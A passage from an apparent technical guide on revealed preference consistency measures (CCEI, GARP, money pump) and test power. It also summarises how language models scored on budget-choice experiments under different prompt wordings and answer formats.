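When a record contains many cycles, the tester has to combine their values. Echenique and colleagues recommended the mean or the median, but 25 observations can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten. In a comment on their paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that computing either is computationally hard, and they proposed the highest and lowest values instead, which are quick to compute. Others look only at short cycles. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, for example, average over contradictions between pairs of observations. Kader estimates the full mean from random samples of cycles. On a supermarket dataset with 396 inconsistent households, this took seconds and gave results close to those from cycles of at most four observations.

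The mean can fall when an agent makes more mistakes. In Kader's worked example, the first two purchases form a cycle with an index of 25%. The third purchase creates two more violations, of 12.5% and 20%, which lowers the mean to about 19%. Andrews points out that the index also has the drawback of jumping after some tiny changes in a bundle, whereas the CCEI changes smoothly. Such jumps matter to a developer who wants to use the score as a training penalty.

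### How the indices can disagree

Imagine two agents that each spend $60 a week for ten weeks. In odd weeks coffee costs $10 a kilo and tea $20, and in even weeks the prices are swapped.

One agent orders 1 kg of coffee and 2.5 kg of tea in odd weeks, and 1 kg of coffee and 4 kg of tea in even weeks. In week 10, it instead orders 2.5 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea. That order contradicts the orders from all five odd weeks, and in each comparison the agent passed up a $15 saving.

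The other agent always buys slightly too much of the expensive good. It orders 1.8 kg of coffee and 2.1 kg of tea in odd weeks and the reverse in even weeks. Its choice in every odd week contradicts its choice in every even week, but it passed up only $3 in savings.

| Index | One big lapse | Many small lapses |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Varian's index (average fraction) | 0.975 | 0.975 |
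| Houtman–Maks | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Money pump (mean over pairs of weeks) | 25% | 5% |
| Minimum cost | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The agent with many small lapses scores better on the CCEI and the money pump index, the agent with a single big lapse scores better on Houtman–Maks, and the two score the same on the other two indices. The mean money pump is also a poor guide to the total at stake, because a trader who reordered the purchases as profitably as possible could take $30 from either agent over the ten weeks. Houtman–Maks is therefore more useful to a principal who wants to know how often an agent goes wrong, and the CCEI is more useful to one who wants to limit the damage from a single order.

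Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that correlations between consistency and characteristics such as income can change sign when researchers measure inconsistency in dollars instead of percentages, though less so with experimental data. A consistency score in one setting also does not necessarily predict a score in another. Chen and colleagues compared the supermarket purchases of 1,055 shoppers with their choices in an investment experiment and found no correlation between consistency in the two settings, whether they used the CCEI, Houtman–Maks, the money pump index or the minimum cost index.

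### Does a low CCEI mean wasted money?

Researchers often describe a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of their income. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) uses similar language, concluding from a revealed preference analysis that Danish households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget on average.

Echenique objects that the idea of waste makes sense only if the consumer could have achieved the same thing for less, and that these studies don't specify what that thing is. It can't be the utility the consumer was maximising, because no utility function fits choices that violate GARP.

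A critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) of 0.8 does not mean that a consumer could have bought the same bundles for 20% less, as a small example from Echenique shows. With the example scaled up to a budget of $10, the consumer first faces prices of $0.50 and $1 and buys 4 units of the first good and 8 of the second. The prices then change to $1 and $0.50, and the consumer buys 10 units of the first good and none of the second. These choices have a CCEI of 0.8. Buying both bundles at the second set of prices would have saved $2 of the $20 spent, or 10%. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved $7, or 35%.

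Polisson and Quah defend the index by giving it a more exact meaning. They call a purchase cost-efficient if no cheaper bundle would have given the agent the same utility. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a well-behaved utility function under which the agent could not have saved materially more than 20% on any purchase without being worse off. For any well-behaved utility function, there is also at least one purchase on which the agent could have saved almost 20% without being worse off. This interpretation suits an agent buying for a principal who has other uses for the money.

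Echenique accepts this account and recommends that researchers adopt its wording. The remaining dispute is mostly about the shorthand, and Echenique has the better case, because a statement about the worst purchase doesn't describe total spending. The agent with one big lapse has a CCEI of 0.75, but reordering its purchases would have saved only 5% of what it spent. Echenique also mentions Dziewulski's alternative interpretation, in which a low score reflects a consumer's inability to tell similar bundles apart.

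A further objection concerns using the CCEI to rank people. Echenique imagines shoppers with two sets of tastes, like Jekyll and Hyde. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, although Alice's preferences are much more stable. (Houtman–Maks does separate them, at 9 of 10 against 5 of 10.)

The CCEI can rank shoppers in the wrong order. In an example with four goods, one shopper's first self splits its money equally between two goods, and the second self splits it between the other two. Another shopper's selves each spend everything on a single good, so their spending shares are further apart. At the prices Echenique chooses, the first shopper's CCEI is about 0.42 and the second's is about 0.5. Echenique says this example also counts against Varian's index and the money pump index. He advises reporting several measures and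 explaining the weaknesses of each.

### Ties and round prices

The CCEI can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 per 100 g, and the agent spends $10 on 400 g of coffee and 600 g of tea when it could have bought 600 g of coffee and 400 g of tea for the same money. The next week coffee rises to $2, and the agent buys that second bundle for $16, when the first would have cost $14. The first choice implies that the first bundle is at least as good as the second, and the second choice implies that the second is strictly better, so GARP fails. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, the agent can no longer buy the second bundle in the first week. This removes the violation, so the CCEI is 1.

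Varian's index is also 1 here, and the minimum cost index is 0 because dropping a tie costs nothing. The Houtman–Maks index falls to 1 of 2, and the money pump index is 2/26, or 7.7%. Echenique cites a 2015 paper in which Murphy and Banerjee argue that such cases are less rare than one might think.

Andrews proves that a tester can avoid the problem by drawing each observation's prices independently from a continuous distribution, and either fixing the budgets or drawing them independently of the prices. The proof also assumes that the agent spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on that observation's prices and budget. Under these conditions, with probability one, the CCEI is 1 if and only if the choices satisfy GARP.

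A tie occurs only if one observation's prices make a bundle from another observation cost exactly the whole budget. With two goods, the prices that do this lie on a line, and prices drawn from a continuous distribution fall on that line with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of observations, so the probability of any tie is also zero. Without ties, each bundle the agent passed over in a violating cycle cost strictly less than the full budget for that choice. The cycle therefore remains after a small enough cut to every budget, so the CCEI must be below 1.

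Prices in whole cents don't quite meet the first condition, though fine-grained random prices produce far fewer ties than round ones. An agent that remembers its earlier orders and adjusts to them violates the last condition. Reporting the GARP result alongside the CCEI takes little effort and shows any discrepancy directly.

### The 0.95 rule of thumb

The usual cut-off above which an agent counts as consistent is 0.95. Echenique traces it to a 1993 working paper in which Varian suggested the number for "sentimental reasons", because economists knew it from statistical significance. Varian acknowledged that it had no real basis.

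A 5% significance level limits how often a test rejects a true hypothesis by chance. A CCEI of 0.95 instead means that the tester must disregard savings of up to 5% of a budget to remove the violations, and it does not give a probability of error. The agent with many small lapses has a CCEI of exactly 0.95, although the tester would have to drop half of its orders to make the rest consistent. Cherchye, Demuynck, De Rock and Lanier proposed a statistical alternative in 2020. Their test takes random behaviour as the null hypothesis and rejects it if the observed CCEI is high enough.

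No fixed CCEI cut-off works for every set of budgets. In another of Echenique's examples, a shopper spends 98% of the budget on the second of three goods and then, after a change of tastes, 98% on the third. If the second good becomes cheap and the third expensive when the shopper's tastes change, the CCEI is about 0.2. If the first good becomes cheap instead, the same change of tastes produces no violation, and the CCEI is 1.

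## Choosing prices and budgets so that the test can fail

CCEI scores depend so heavily on the budgets that a high score means little until the tester knows how easily the agent could have scored badly. Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* that when choices pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or whether its conditions are so weak that almost any behaviour would pass. Economists therefore calculate the test's power, which is the probability that it detects inconsistency in a specified alternative behaviour, usually random spending.

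### Budgets that cannot produce a violation

Suppose the office agent always pays $10 a kilo for coffee and $20 for tea, while its weekly budget varies between $30 and $80. If it spends everything, it can never afford a bundle from an $80 week in a $30 week. When budgets differ, a bundle can be revealed preferred only to bundles bought with a smaller budget, so the preferences can't form a cycle. The agent would pass even if it chose at random. Repeating a budget doesn't help, because all the bundles from those weeks cost the same and GARP allows ties.

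A violation therefore requires at least two budgets that cross, meaning each allows some bundles the other doesn't. Ordinary purchase records often lack such budgets. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note that tests on annual household data may be weak because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. A principal who checks a growing firm's invoices may have the same problem.

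It also matters where the budgets cross. In the office's first two weeks, the agent had $50 to spend each week. Coffee cost $10 and tea cost $20 in the first week, and the prices were swapped in the second. The two orders contradict each other only if the agent spends more than two-thirds of its money on the more expensive good in both weeks. An agent that picks a random point on each budget line does this a third of the time in each week, so it fails the two-week test with probability only 1/9, or about 11%.

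Closer prices make contradictions more likely but also smaller. If the prices were in a ratio of 4 to 3, an agent would contradict itself by spending more than four-sevenths of its budget each week on whichever good was more expensive, and random orders would conflict 18% of the time. When two goods swap prices and one costs r times as much as the other, a bundle from one week costs at least 1/r of the budget at the other week's prices, so the CCEI can't fall below 1/r. With a ratio of 1.05, every agent scores above 0.95, however erratic its choices.

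### Simulating random spending

In 1962, Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) used such consumers to measure the power of revealed preference tests. Crawford and De Rock (2013) write in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that rational choice has many alternatives, with no obvious benchmark among them, but that Bronars's approach remains the most popular.

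A tester can run the calculation before asking the agent anything:

1. List the exact prices and budgets that the agent will face.
2. For each budget, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every good and take minus its natural logarithm. Divide each result by their sum to get the share of the budget spent on that good.
3. Convert the shares into quantities by multiplying by the budget and dividing by the prices. If the agent has to answer in whole units, round these quantities in the same way.
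4. Check the simulated record for GARP violations and calculate its CCEI.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The proportion of simulated records that violate GARP is the power against random spending, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

The logarithms make every division of the budget equally likely. Dividing the original random numbers by their sum would produce too many nearly even splits. With two goods, the standard deviation of spending shares would be 0.238 instead of 0.289. Andreoni and colleagues report matching figures for two versions of Bronars's method. In an experiment on generosity, the estimated power was 59% using the version with the smaller spread and 75% using the other.

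Participants in that experiment divided money between themselves and another person. In a second experiment, they chose gambles, trading the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The table compares the participants with simulated spenders that choose at random.

| | Generosity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random spenders who violate GARP | 75% | 91% |
| Random spenders with a CCEI below 0.95 | 59% | 80% |
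| Participants who violated GARP | 9% | 44% |
| Participants with a CCEI below 0.95 | 2% | 14% |

A tester who accepts any CCEI of at least 0.95 should report the power for that rule, which is 59% in the generosity experiment. Allowing errors also lowers power. In one test in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices pass 9% of the time when the tester allows no errors and 41% when the tester allows two.

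More budgets raise power quickly. *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) shows how to estimate the minimum power without a simulation. As Andreoni and colleagues describe it, the method uses sets of independent comparisons. For example, 24 weeks of swapping coffee and tea prices contain 12 separate pairs, each with a 1/9 chance of a contradiction. The probability of at least one contradiction is 1 − (8/9)¹², or about 76%. The true power is higher because this calculation ignores comparisons between weeks in different pairs.

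### Selten's area and predictive success

Reinhard Selten proposed measuring how restrictive a theory is by its area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. For GARP, the area is the share of all possible ways to spend the given budgets that pass the test. This equals the probability that uniformly random spending passes, so it is 1 minus Bronars's power.

Selten's measure of predictive success is the observed pass rate minus the area. It is close to 1 when nearly everyone passes a test that few random spenders would pass, and close to 0 when people pass about as often as random spenders. In the generosity experiment, 91% passed and the area was 25%, which gives 0.66. In the risk experiment, 56% passed and the area was 9%, which gives 0.47.

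Subtracting average CCEIs instead reverses the ranking of the two experiments. In the generosity experiment, participants averaged 0.998 and random spenders 0.88, a difference of about 0.12. In the risk experiment, the averages were 0.98 and 0.82, a difference of 0.16. The risk experiment led to more violations, but most were small compared with those of random spenders. Crawford and De Rock note that Selten derived his difference formula from a particular set of axioms and that other axioms would give other formulas. A tester should therefore also report the pass rate and the area separately.

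### Why adding goods weakens the test

Crawford and Tian show that adding goods reduces the share of possible choices that are contradictory, even though choosing among more goods seems harder. In their illustration with two budgets and two goods, about 82% (40/49) of the possible choices are consistent with a single preference ordering. With a third good, the share rises to about 95%.

They prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the area approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods, K, grows. It is at least 1 − C·e^(−cK), where C is the number of possible cycles among the observations and c is a positive constant that depends on the prices. The theorem assumes that, when each price is divided by its observation's budget, the ratio between any good's prices in two observations stays within fixed limits as goods are added. It also assumes that relative prices continue to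 differ across goods, so that the budgets don't become nearly parallel.

The proof uses the price ratios between successive observations in a possible cycle. For each good, these ratios multiply to 1, because the cycle ends at the observation where it began. The ordinary average of unequal positive numbers is larger than their geometric mean, so on at least one step of the cycle the average ratio across goods is above 1. On that step, a bundle with spending spread evenly over all the goods would have cost more than the budget. The step can reveal a preference only if the agent had concentrated its spending on goods that were relatively cheap in the other observation. With many goods, random spending is rarely that concentrated, just as a long series of coin tosses rarely gives 80% heads.

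The office example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose half of the goods cost $10 a kilo and the other half $20, the two halves swap prices every week, and the agent has $50 to spend each week. As before, two orders at different prices contradict each other only if the agent spends more than two-thirds of its money on the expensive half both times. The table gives exact probabilities for random spending.

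| Number of goods | Chance that an order is lopsided enough | Chance that two orders at different prices conflict | Weeks needed for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 20 |
| 4 | 26% | 6.7% | 26 |
| 10 | 14% | 2.1% | 48 |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% | 110 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.006% | about 930 |

Crawford and Tian caution that their theorem holds in the limit, so adding one more good need not raise the share of possible behaviour that passes for every set of budgets. To gauge the effect in practice, they ran simulations with price variation modelled on grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area from 1993 to 1995. With 10 observations, the share that passes exceeds 90% once there are 9 goods and 95% once there are 11. With 20 observations, it takes 13 and 15 goods to reach those levels. Even with 50 observations, the share reaches 95% by 20 goods.

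### Which remedies help

Crawford and Tian also tested ways to restore the test's power. Bringing relative prices closer together helps, because the budgets then cross more often. With 25 observations, halving the spread of prices (the standard deviation of their logarithms) raises the number of goods at which the area reaches 90% from 14 to 42. But the violations also tend to be smaller, as in the two-good example, so the improvement is less for a tester who relies on the CCEI.

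Assuming that preferences are separable has a larger effect. Separability means that the agent's preferences within one group of goods, such as drinks, don't depend on what it buys from other groups. The tester can then check each group separately as well as all the goods together. With 24 goods and 10 observations, the area without this assumption is 0.9996. Dividing the goods into three groups of eight lowers it to 0.73, and dividing them into six groups of four lowers it to 0.07. These two figures are upper bounds, because a complete test of this kind of separability is computationally hard. However, an agent that fails may have a stable ordering that isn't separable. For example, an office that buys more milk when it buys more coffee could fail if the tester puts the two in different groups.

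Choi and colleagues' 2014 experimental design also does better than the grocery prices. For each budget, they drew the largest affordable quantity of each good at random from a fixed range, and discarded budgets on which both quantities fell in the lower part of the range. Such budgets tend to lie entirely inside the others, where they can't produce a contradiction. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with 20 goods and 25 observations, this design has an area of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for the grocery-based prices.

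Another approach is to adapt each budget to the agent's last choice, so that the agent can just afford its previous bundle at the new prices. This makes sense with two budgets, because a budget line through the chosen bundle leaves the most room for a contradiction at those prices. But when Crawford and Tian drew the new prices at random, with 10 goods and 20 observations, the adaptive design did worse than the ordinary random design, with an area of 0.97 compared with 0.77. One extreme set of prices can push the next budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others. The method also creates an exact tie at every step, which can keep violations from lowering the CCEI.

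Andrews, by contrast, suggests that training language models on GARP "may have more bite in richer settings", where it is much easier to collect data from models than from people. His argument relies on collecting many more observations, while Crawford and Tian hold the number fixed. In the office example, 20 weeks of orders give 97% power with 2 goods but only 24% with 20 goods, and extending the test to 110 weeks raises the power with 20 goods to 95%. Collecting choices from 110 budgets is feasible with a language model, but a test with 50 goods needs over 900, and the number keeps growing roughly exponentially as goods are added.

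Andrews may also be right for a reason that the area doesn't measure. A real agent may make more mistakes when it handles twenty prices at once, so it could fail more often even as random spenders fail less often. To find out, a tester would have to increase the number of budgets along with the number of goods and compare the agent with random spending each time. Without that comparison, a better score with more goods may only mean that the test has become easier.

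### What power against random spending leaves out

Few agents spend at random, and a test that catches random spending may miss other kinds of inconsistency. An agent might normally spend half its money on coffee and half on tea but choose at random one week in ten. The 20-week test that catches a fully random spender 97% of the time catches this agent only about 8% of the time. The tester would need 134 weeks to catch it 80% of the time.

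A test can miss some simple rules entirely. One such rule is to always spend 60% of the budget on whichever good costs more. When the goods swap prices in a ratio of 2 to 1, this rule never produces a violation, however many weeks the test lasts, because a contradiction requires spending more than two-thirds on the costlier good. When the ratio is 4 to 3, every pair of orders at different prices is a contradiction. The 2-to-1 design therefore has no power against this rule, even though it has high power against random spending. Some other rules, such as always spending fixed shares of the budget on each good, pass under any design because they fit an ordering.

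Andreoni and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring power with participants' actual choices. One method creates artificial participants by drawing a choice for each budget at random from everyone's choices on that budget. In one example, two people each choose consistently from two budgets. Depending on what they choose, the artificial participants violate GARP 25% of the time or never, while uniform random spending violates it about 12% of the time in both cases. The method can overstate power when people have very different tastes, because it may combine the choices of two consistent people who would never choose alike. The researchers' weighted version reduces this problem by drawing mostly from people who chose similarly on the other budgets.

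For an agent that passes, they also propose the Afriat Power Index, which measures how much the budgets would have to expand before the choices violated GARP. The tester can calculate it with the CCEI program by using values of e above 1 and leaving out each bundle's comparison with itself. In the generosity experiment, 71% of the participants who satisfied GARP had an index of 1, which means the test was as strict as possible by this measure, because even the smallest expansion would have produced a violation. But a single pair of budgets that crosses near the agent's choices is enough to give a good index, even if all the others cross far away.

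### A design to start from

Three goods and 50 budgets are a reasonable choice for a first test of an AI agent. At least three goods are needed for a chain of choices to reveal a conflict that comparing pairs of choices would miss. If the agent's job involves only two goods, 25 budgets can be enough. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25, and 99.9% of simulated random spenders failed its tests. With more goods, the tester should add budgets until the simulated power is back to at least 95%.

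To set the prices, the tester can give the agent $100 each time and draw the largest quantity of each good that $100 could buy, independently and uniformly between 20 and 100 units. Dividing $100 by these quantities gives prices between $1 and $5. If all the quantities are below 50, the tester should draw that budget again, which extends the rule of Choi and colleagues to three goods. Some prices will be close together and others far apart, which makes large violations possible while still exposing some rules that fail only when prices are close. Independent random draws also make exact ties unlikely.

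Agents that the tester wants to compare should face the same list of budgets, since a different list may be easier to pass. Beside each agent's CCEI and GARP result, the tester should report three figures from simulations on that list:

- the share of random spenders who violate GARP
- the share of random spenders whose CCEI is at least as high as the agent's
- the share of violations found in a simulated agent that follows a stable ordering but chooses at random one time in ten.

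If the tester suspects that the agent follows a particular rule, they can simulate that rule on the same budgets to see whether the test could detect it.

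## Putting budget choices to language models, and what they chose

To give a language model a budget choice, a tester has to describe the budget in text and decide what role to give the model, whether to show it its earlier answers, how to word the prices and what form the answer should take. These decisions don't change what the agent can afford, so an agent with a stable preference ordering should buy the same bundles however the tester asks. In experiments, some of these decisions have changed a model's score by far more than the gap between models' and people's scores.

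### GPT-3.5 and its 25 budgets

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model is long out of date, but later studies copied the design. The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and use its best judgment to find the solutions it liked most. They explained the task and asked three comprehension questions 25 times each, and the model answered correctly every time. It then divided each of 25 budgets of 100 points between two goods, with randomly drawn prices.

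The researchers used four pairs of goods and ran each version 100 times, which produced 10,000 decisions. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0. In a parallel experiment, 347 people from a representative US sample did the same tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the main version or to one of two variations.

| Domain | The two goods | GPT-3.5 runs without a GARP violation | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people |
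|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | payments in two equally likely events | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | payments today and in a month | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | payments to oneself and to a stranger | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | meat and tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The model scored higher than people in every domain, on budgets where 99.9% of simulated random spenders violate GARP. Its scores were also higher than those in earlier human studies, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 and averaged 0.918. But the 100 runs in each domain came from one model, so they can't show how consistent language models are in general.

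Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model reacted to prices. They calculated the rank correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative quantities bought, which is −1 if a good's share of the basket always falls when its relative price rises. The averages were between −0.95 and −0.99 for the model and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people. This check is limited because an agent that ignores prices and always spends 50 points on each good would also get −1, since 50 points buy less of a good when its price rises.

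### One rule for meat, money and strangers

The preferences that the researchers estimated give a better idea of what the model was doing. After dropping runs and people with a CCEI below 0.95, they fitted a utility function with two parameters. For the social and food tasks it was

U(x, y) = (αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ)^(1/ρ), with the exponent p equal to ρ,

and for risk and time they used a closely related form. The weight α is the importance of the first good. The parameter ρ describes how readily the agent swaps one good for the other. When α is a half and ρ is 1, the agent spends everything on the cheaper good. When ρ is close to 0, it spends a fixed share of its budget on each, and when ρ is very negative, it buys the two goods in fixed proportions.

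| Domain | α is the weight on | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | the larger payment | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | today's payment | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | one's own payment | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | meat | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

The model and people differed considerably in the social task, though Chen and colleagues call the differences between them slight. People put nearly three times as much weight on their own payment as on the stranger's, while the model weighted the two almost equally.

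The model's estimates are also oddly similar across the four domains, with both parameters close to 0.5. If both were exactly 0.5, the best choice would be to divide the points in proportion to how many units of each good one point buys. For example, if one point buys 2 units of meat or 3 units of tomatoes, the agent would spend 40 points on meat and 60 on tomatoes. The main prompt gave prices in this form, as "1 point = X units", so a model could get a perfect CCEI by splitting its points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were.

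The averages don't prove that GPT-3.5 used this rule in every run. But the rule would explain why its preference for meat over tomatoes matched its preference for today over next month, and why the 100 runs varied so much less than the people did. An agent that follows the rule has a preference ordering in the sense of Afriat's theorem, but a principal might not recognise that ordering as a judgment about meat.

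### Which answers belong to one agent

A GARP test of a language model has to keep the model version and the instructions the same throughout. According to Rawat, the results of revealed preference tests on language models are sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

Assigned personas have had little effect on consistency. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In separate conditions, they assigned 14 personas, which varied gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in CCEI. Chen and colleagues had also found no effect of demographic personas on GPT-3.5, although demographic differences mattered among their human participants.

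A role can change what an agent prefers even if it doesn't make the agent less consistent. Wang and colleagues had the same four models play games in which they shared money, contributed to a common fund or took risks. Personas significantly changed the average choice in 36% of comparisons, and occupations did so in 48%. An agent that answers half of the budgets in one role and half in another could therefore be consistent within each role but fail the consistency test when all its choices are combined.

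### One conversation, one prompt or separate sessions

A tester can give a model 25 budgets in a single prompt, one at a time in a continuing conversation, or each in a new session. Wang and colleagues mainly used a continuing conversation, in which the model could see everything said so far, and compared it with a single prompt. They also tested a version of the conversation that replaced free allocation with a list of 21 options. The figures below are mean CCEIs over 100 runs, given first for risk choices and then for social choices.

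| Model | Main version | All 25 budgets in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The single prompt barely changed the two large models' scores but sharply lowered those of the small ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are less able to reason through the budgets in sequence when they answer everything at once. In the main version, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than the people in Chen and colleagues' experiment in both domains, while Llama was less consistent than people in the risk task.

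Neither experiment compared a continuing conversation with separate sessions, and the difference could be large. A model that can see its earlier answers can repeat the rule it used for the first budget. In a new session it has to choose a rule again, and it may choose a different one. A purchasing agent that starts a new session for every order could therefore be less consistent than its score in a long conversation suggests. A tester can check this by giving the agent the same budgets both ways. If the agent is less consistent in separate sessions, then some of its consistency in the conversation came from seeing its earlier answers.

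### Points per unit or units per point

Chen and colleagues' first variation changed only the wording of the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", so the budget sets stayed the same. In the second, the model chose from 11 listed points on the budget line. Both variations lowered GPT-3.5's mean CCEI in every domain.

| Domain | Units per point | Points per unit | 11 listed options |
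|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the new price wording, 88% of the runs in the social task had a CCEI below 0.9. The model also largely stopped favoring the cheaper good. The correlation between relative prices and quantities rose to −0.05 in the risk task and to +0.27 in the social task, where the model tended to buy relatively more of the good that had become more expensive. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller.

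To explain the result, Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model chooses the midpoint when the wording is unfamiliar, because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing things. That can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that always spends 50 points on each good satisfies GARP at any prices and would have scored 1. The model scored 0.7, so its choices must have been less regular than that.

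The model may have switched between rules. Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend on two goods. At prices of 1 and 9 points per unit, it buys equal quantities, 10 units of each. At prices of 2.5 and 6.25, it splits its points equally and buys 20 units of the first good and 8 of the second. Either rule would pass the test if the agent kept to it. But the second bundle would have cost only 92 points at the first prices, and the first bundle only 87.5 points at the second, so the two choices contradict each other and the CCEI is 0.92.

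Arithmetic may also have contributed, because working out how many units 40 points buy now requires division instead of multiplication. A tester could separate the two explanations by printing both forms of the price side by side. If the score recovers, the model probably had trouble converting the prices.

Shops normally quote prices per unit, such as $10 a kilo, so a purchasing agent will usually see the wording on which GPT-3.5 did badly. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the price wording, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 has the same weakness.

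### Writing down an amount or picking from a list

Listing the options spares the model the arithmetic, but GARP assumes that the agent could have bought any bundle within its budget. If the list leaves out the bundle the agent likes best, the agent has to take the next best one, and its choices may then violate GARP even if its preferences are consistent.

The effect is small if the list is fine enough. Suppose the 11 options are evenly spaced, so that the agent can put 0, 10, 20, ..., 100 points on the first good. An agent that would like to spend 55% of its budget on that good must choose 50% or 60%. Under the utility function that produces fixed spending shares, this is equivalent to losing about 0.5% of the budget, so the agent's CCEI can't fall below 0.995. An agent that wants the two goods in fixed proportions loses more, up to the equivalent of 10% of its budget, because the surplus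 of one good is useless to it. Three of GPT-3.5's four averages with listed options were below 0.9, so the gaps in the list can't account for the drop.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model tended to pick the first or last option because "all or nothing" is a common phrase in texts that present options. As with the midpoint, this habit alone doesn't cause violations. Each of these options puts all the points on one good, so a model that always picked the first would buy only that good and get a perfect score. A model that always put all its points on the cheaper good would also get a perfect score. Violations appear when the model switches between the first and last options for some reason other than price.

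So an ordered list can also hide a habit of choosing by position. If the tester shuffles the options in every round, a model that always takes the first one is in effect choosing at random, which the test can detect.

Wang and colleagues listed 21 options, in steps of 5 points, and their results suggest that model size matters. Their two small models became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant change. They conclude that two years of progress from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o removed the loss of consistency caused by listing options. That is plausible, although their prompts also differed from the 2023 prompts in other ways, including a finer list. The format could change the choices even where consistency held up. In the games, listing the options significantly changed the average decision in 55% of comparisons.

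### Refusals, overspending and leftover points

Some answers aren't choices from the budget. GPT-3.5 failed to answer 4.7% of the questions at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8% at a temperature of 1, and Chen and colleagues analysed the rest. Wang and colleagues discarded refusals, answers in the wrong format and allocations that didn't add up to 100 points, then kept asking until they had 25 valid answers. Only Llama gave any invalid answers, in a single run. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 12 published experiments on language models, four of which reported how many answers were invalid.

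Leaving out invalid answers can raise an agent's CCEI but cannot lower it, because each additional observation adds comparisons and removes none. The bias is worse if the model gives invalid answers mainly at awkward prices, where it would also be most likely to contradict itself. A tester should therefore report the CCEI together with the share of first attempts that were invalid.

Overspending and underspending need different treatment. If an agent allocates 70 points to one good and 40 to the other, it has exceeded its 100-point budget. Scaling the answer down to 100 points would credit the agent with a choice it didn't make, so it is better to record an arithmetic error.

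An agent that allocates 60 and 30 points from a budget of 100 has made an affordable choice and left 10 points unspent. If the tester treats the 90 points spent as the budget, the test loses all comparisons with bundles that cost between 90 and 100 points, which makes a wasteful agent look more consistent. If leftover points have value, the tester can treat them as a third good with a price of 1. Otherwise, the tester should count them as waste and report the amount separately.

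### Choosing a prompt for an agent in use

Wang and colleagues turn their findings into seven recommendations for experiments on language models:

- Keep the provider's default temperature and fix the random seed.
- Leave out personas unless the research question needs them.
- Describe the payment in the way that experiments with people do.
- Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
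- Put multiple questions in a continuing conversation.
- Let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list.
- Report the share of invalid answers.

These design choices are sensible for comparing models with people, which is one of their main purposes. A principal who wants to know whether a particular purchasing agent is consistent should sometimes do the opposite. If the agent's normal instructions include a role, the test should include it too. If the agent normally picks from search results and starts a new session for each order, the test should have it do the same. Examples also need care, because one that divides the money in a particular way may suggest a rule for all the budgets that follow. Wang and colleagues found that including examples affected consistency in the social task but not in the risk task.

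The test is worth running with at least two price wordings and two answer formats on the same budgets. The tester can then calculate a CCEI for each version and another for all the answers together. An agent may score high on each version but much lower on the combined answers, which would mean that it follows different preference orderings depending on the prompt.

### Moral trade-offs

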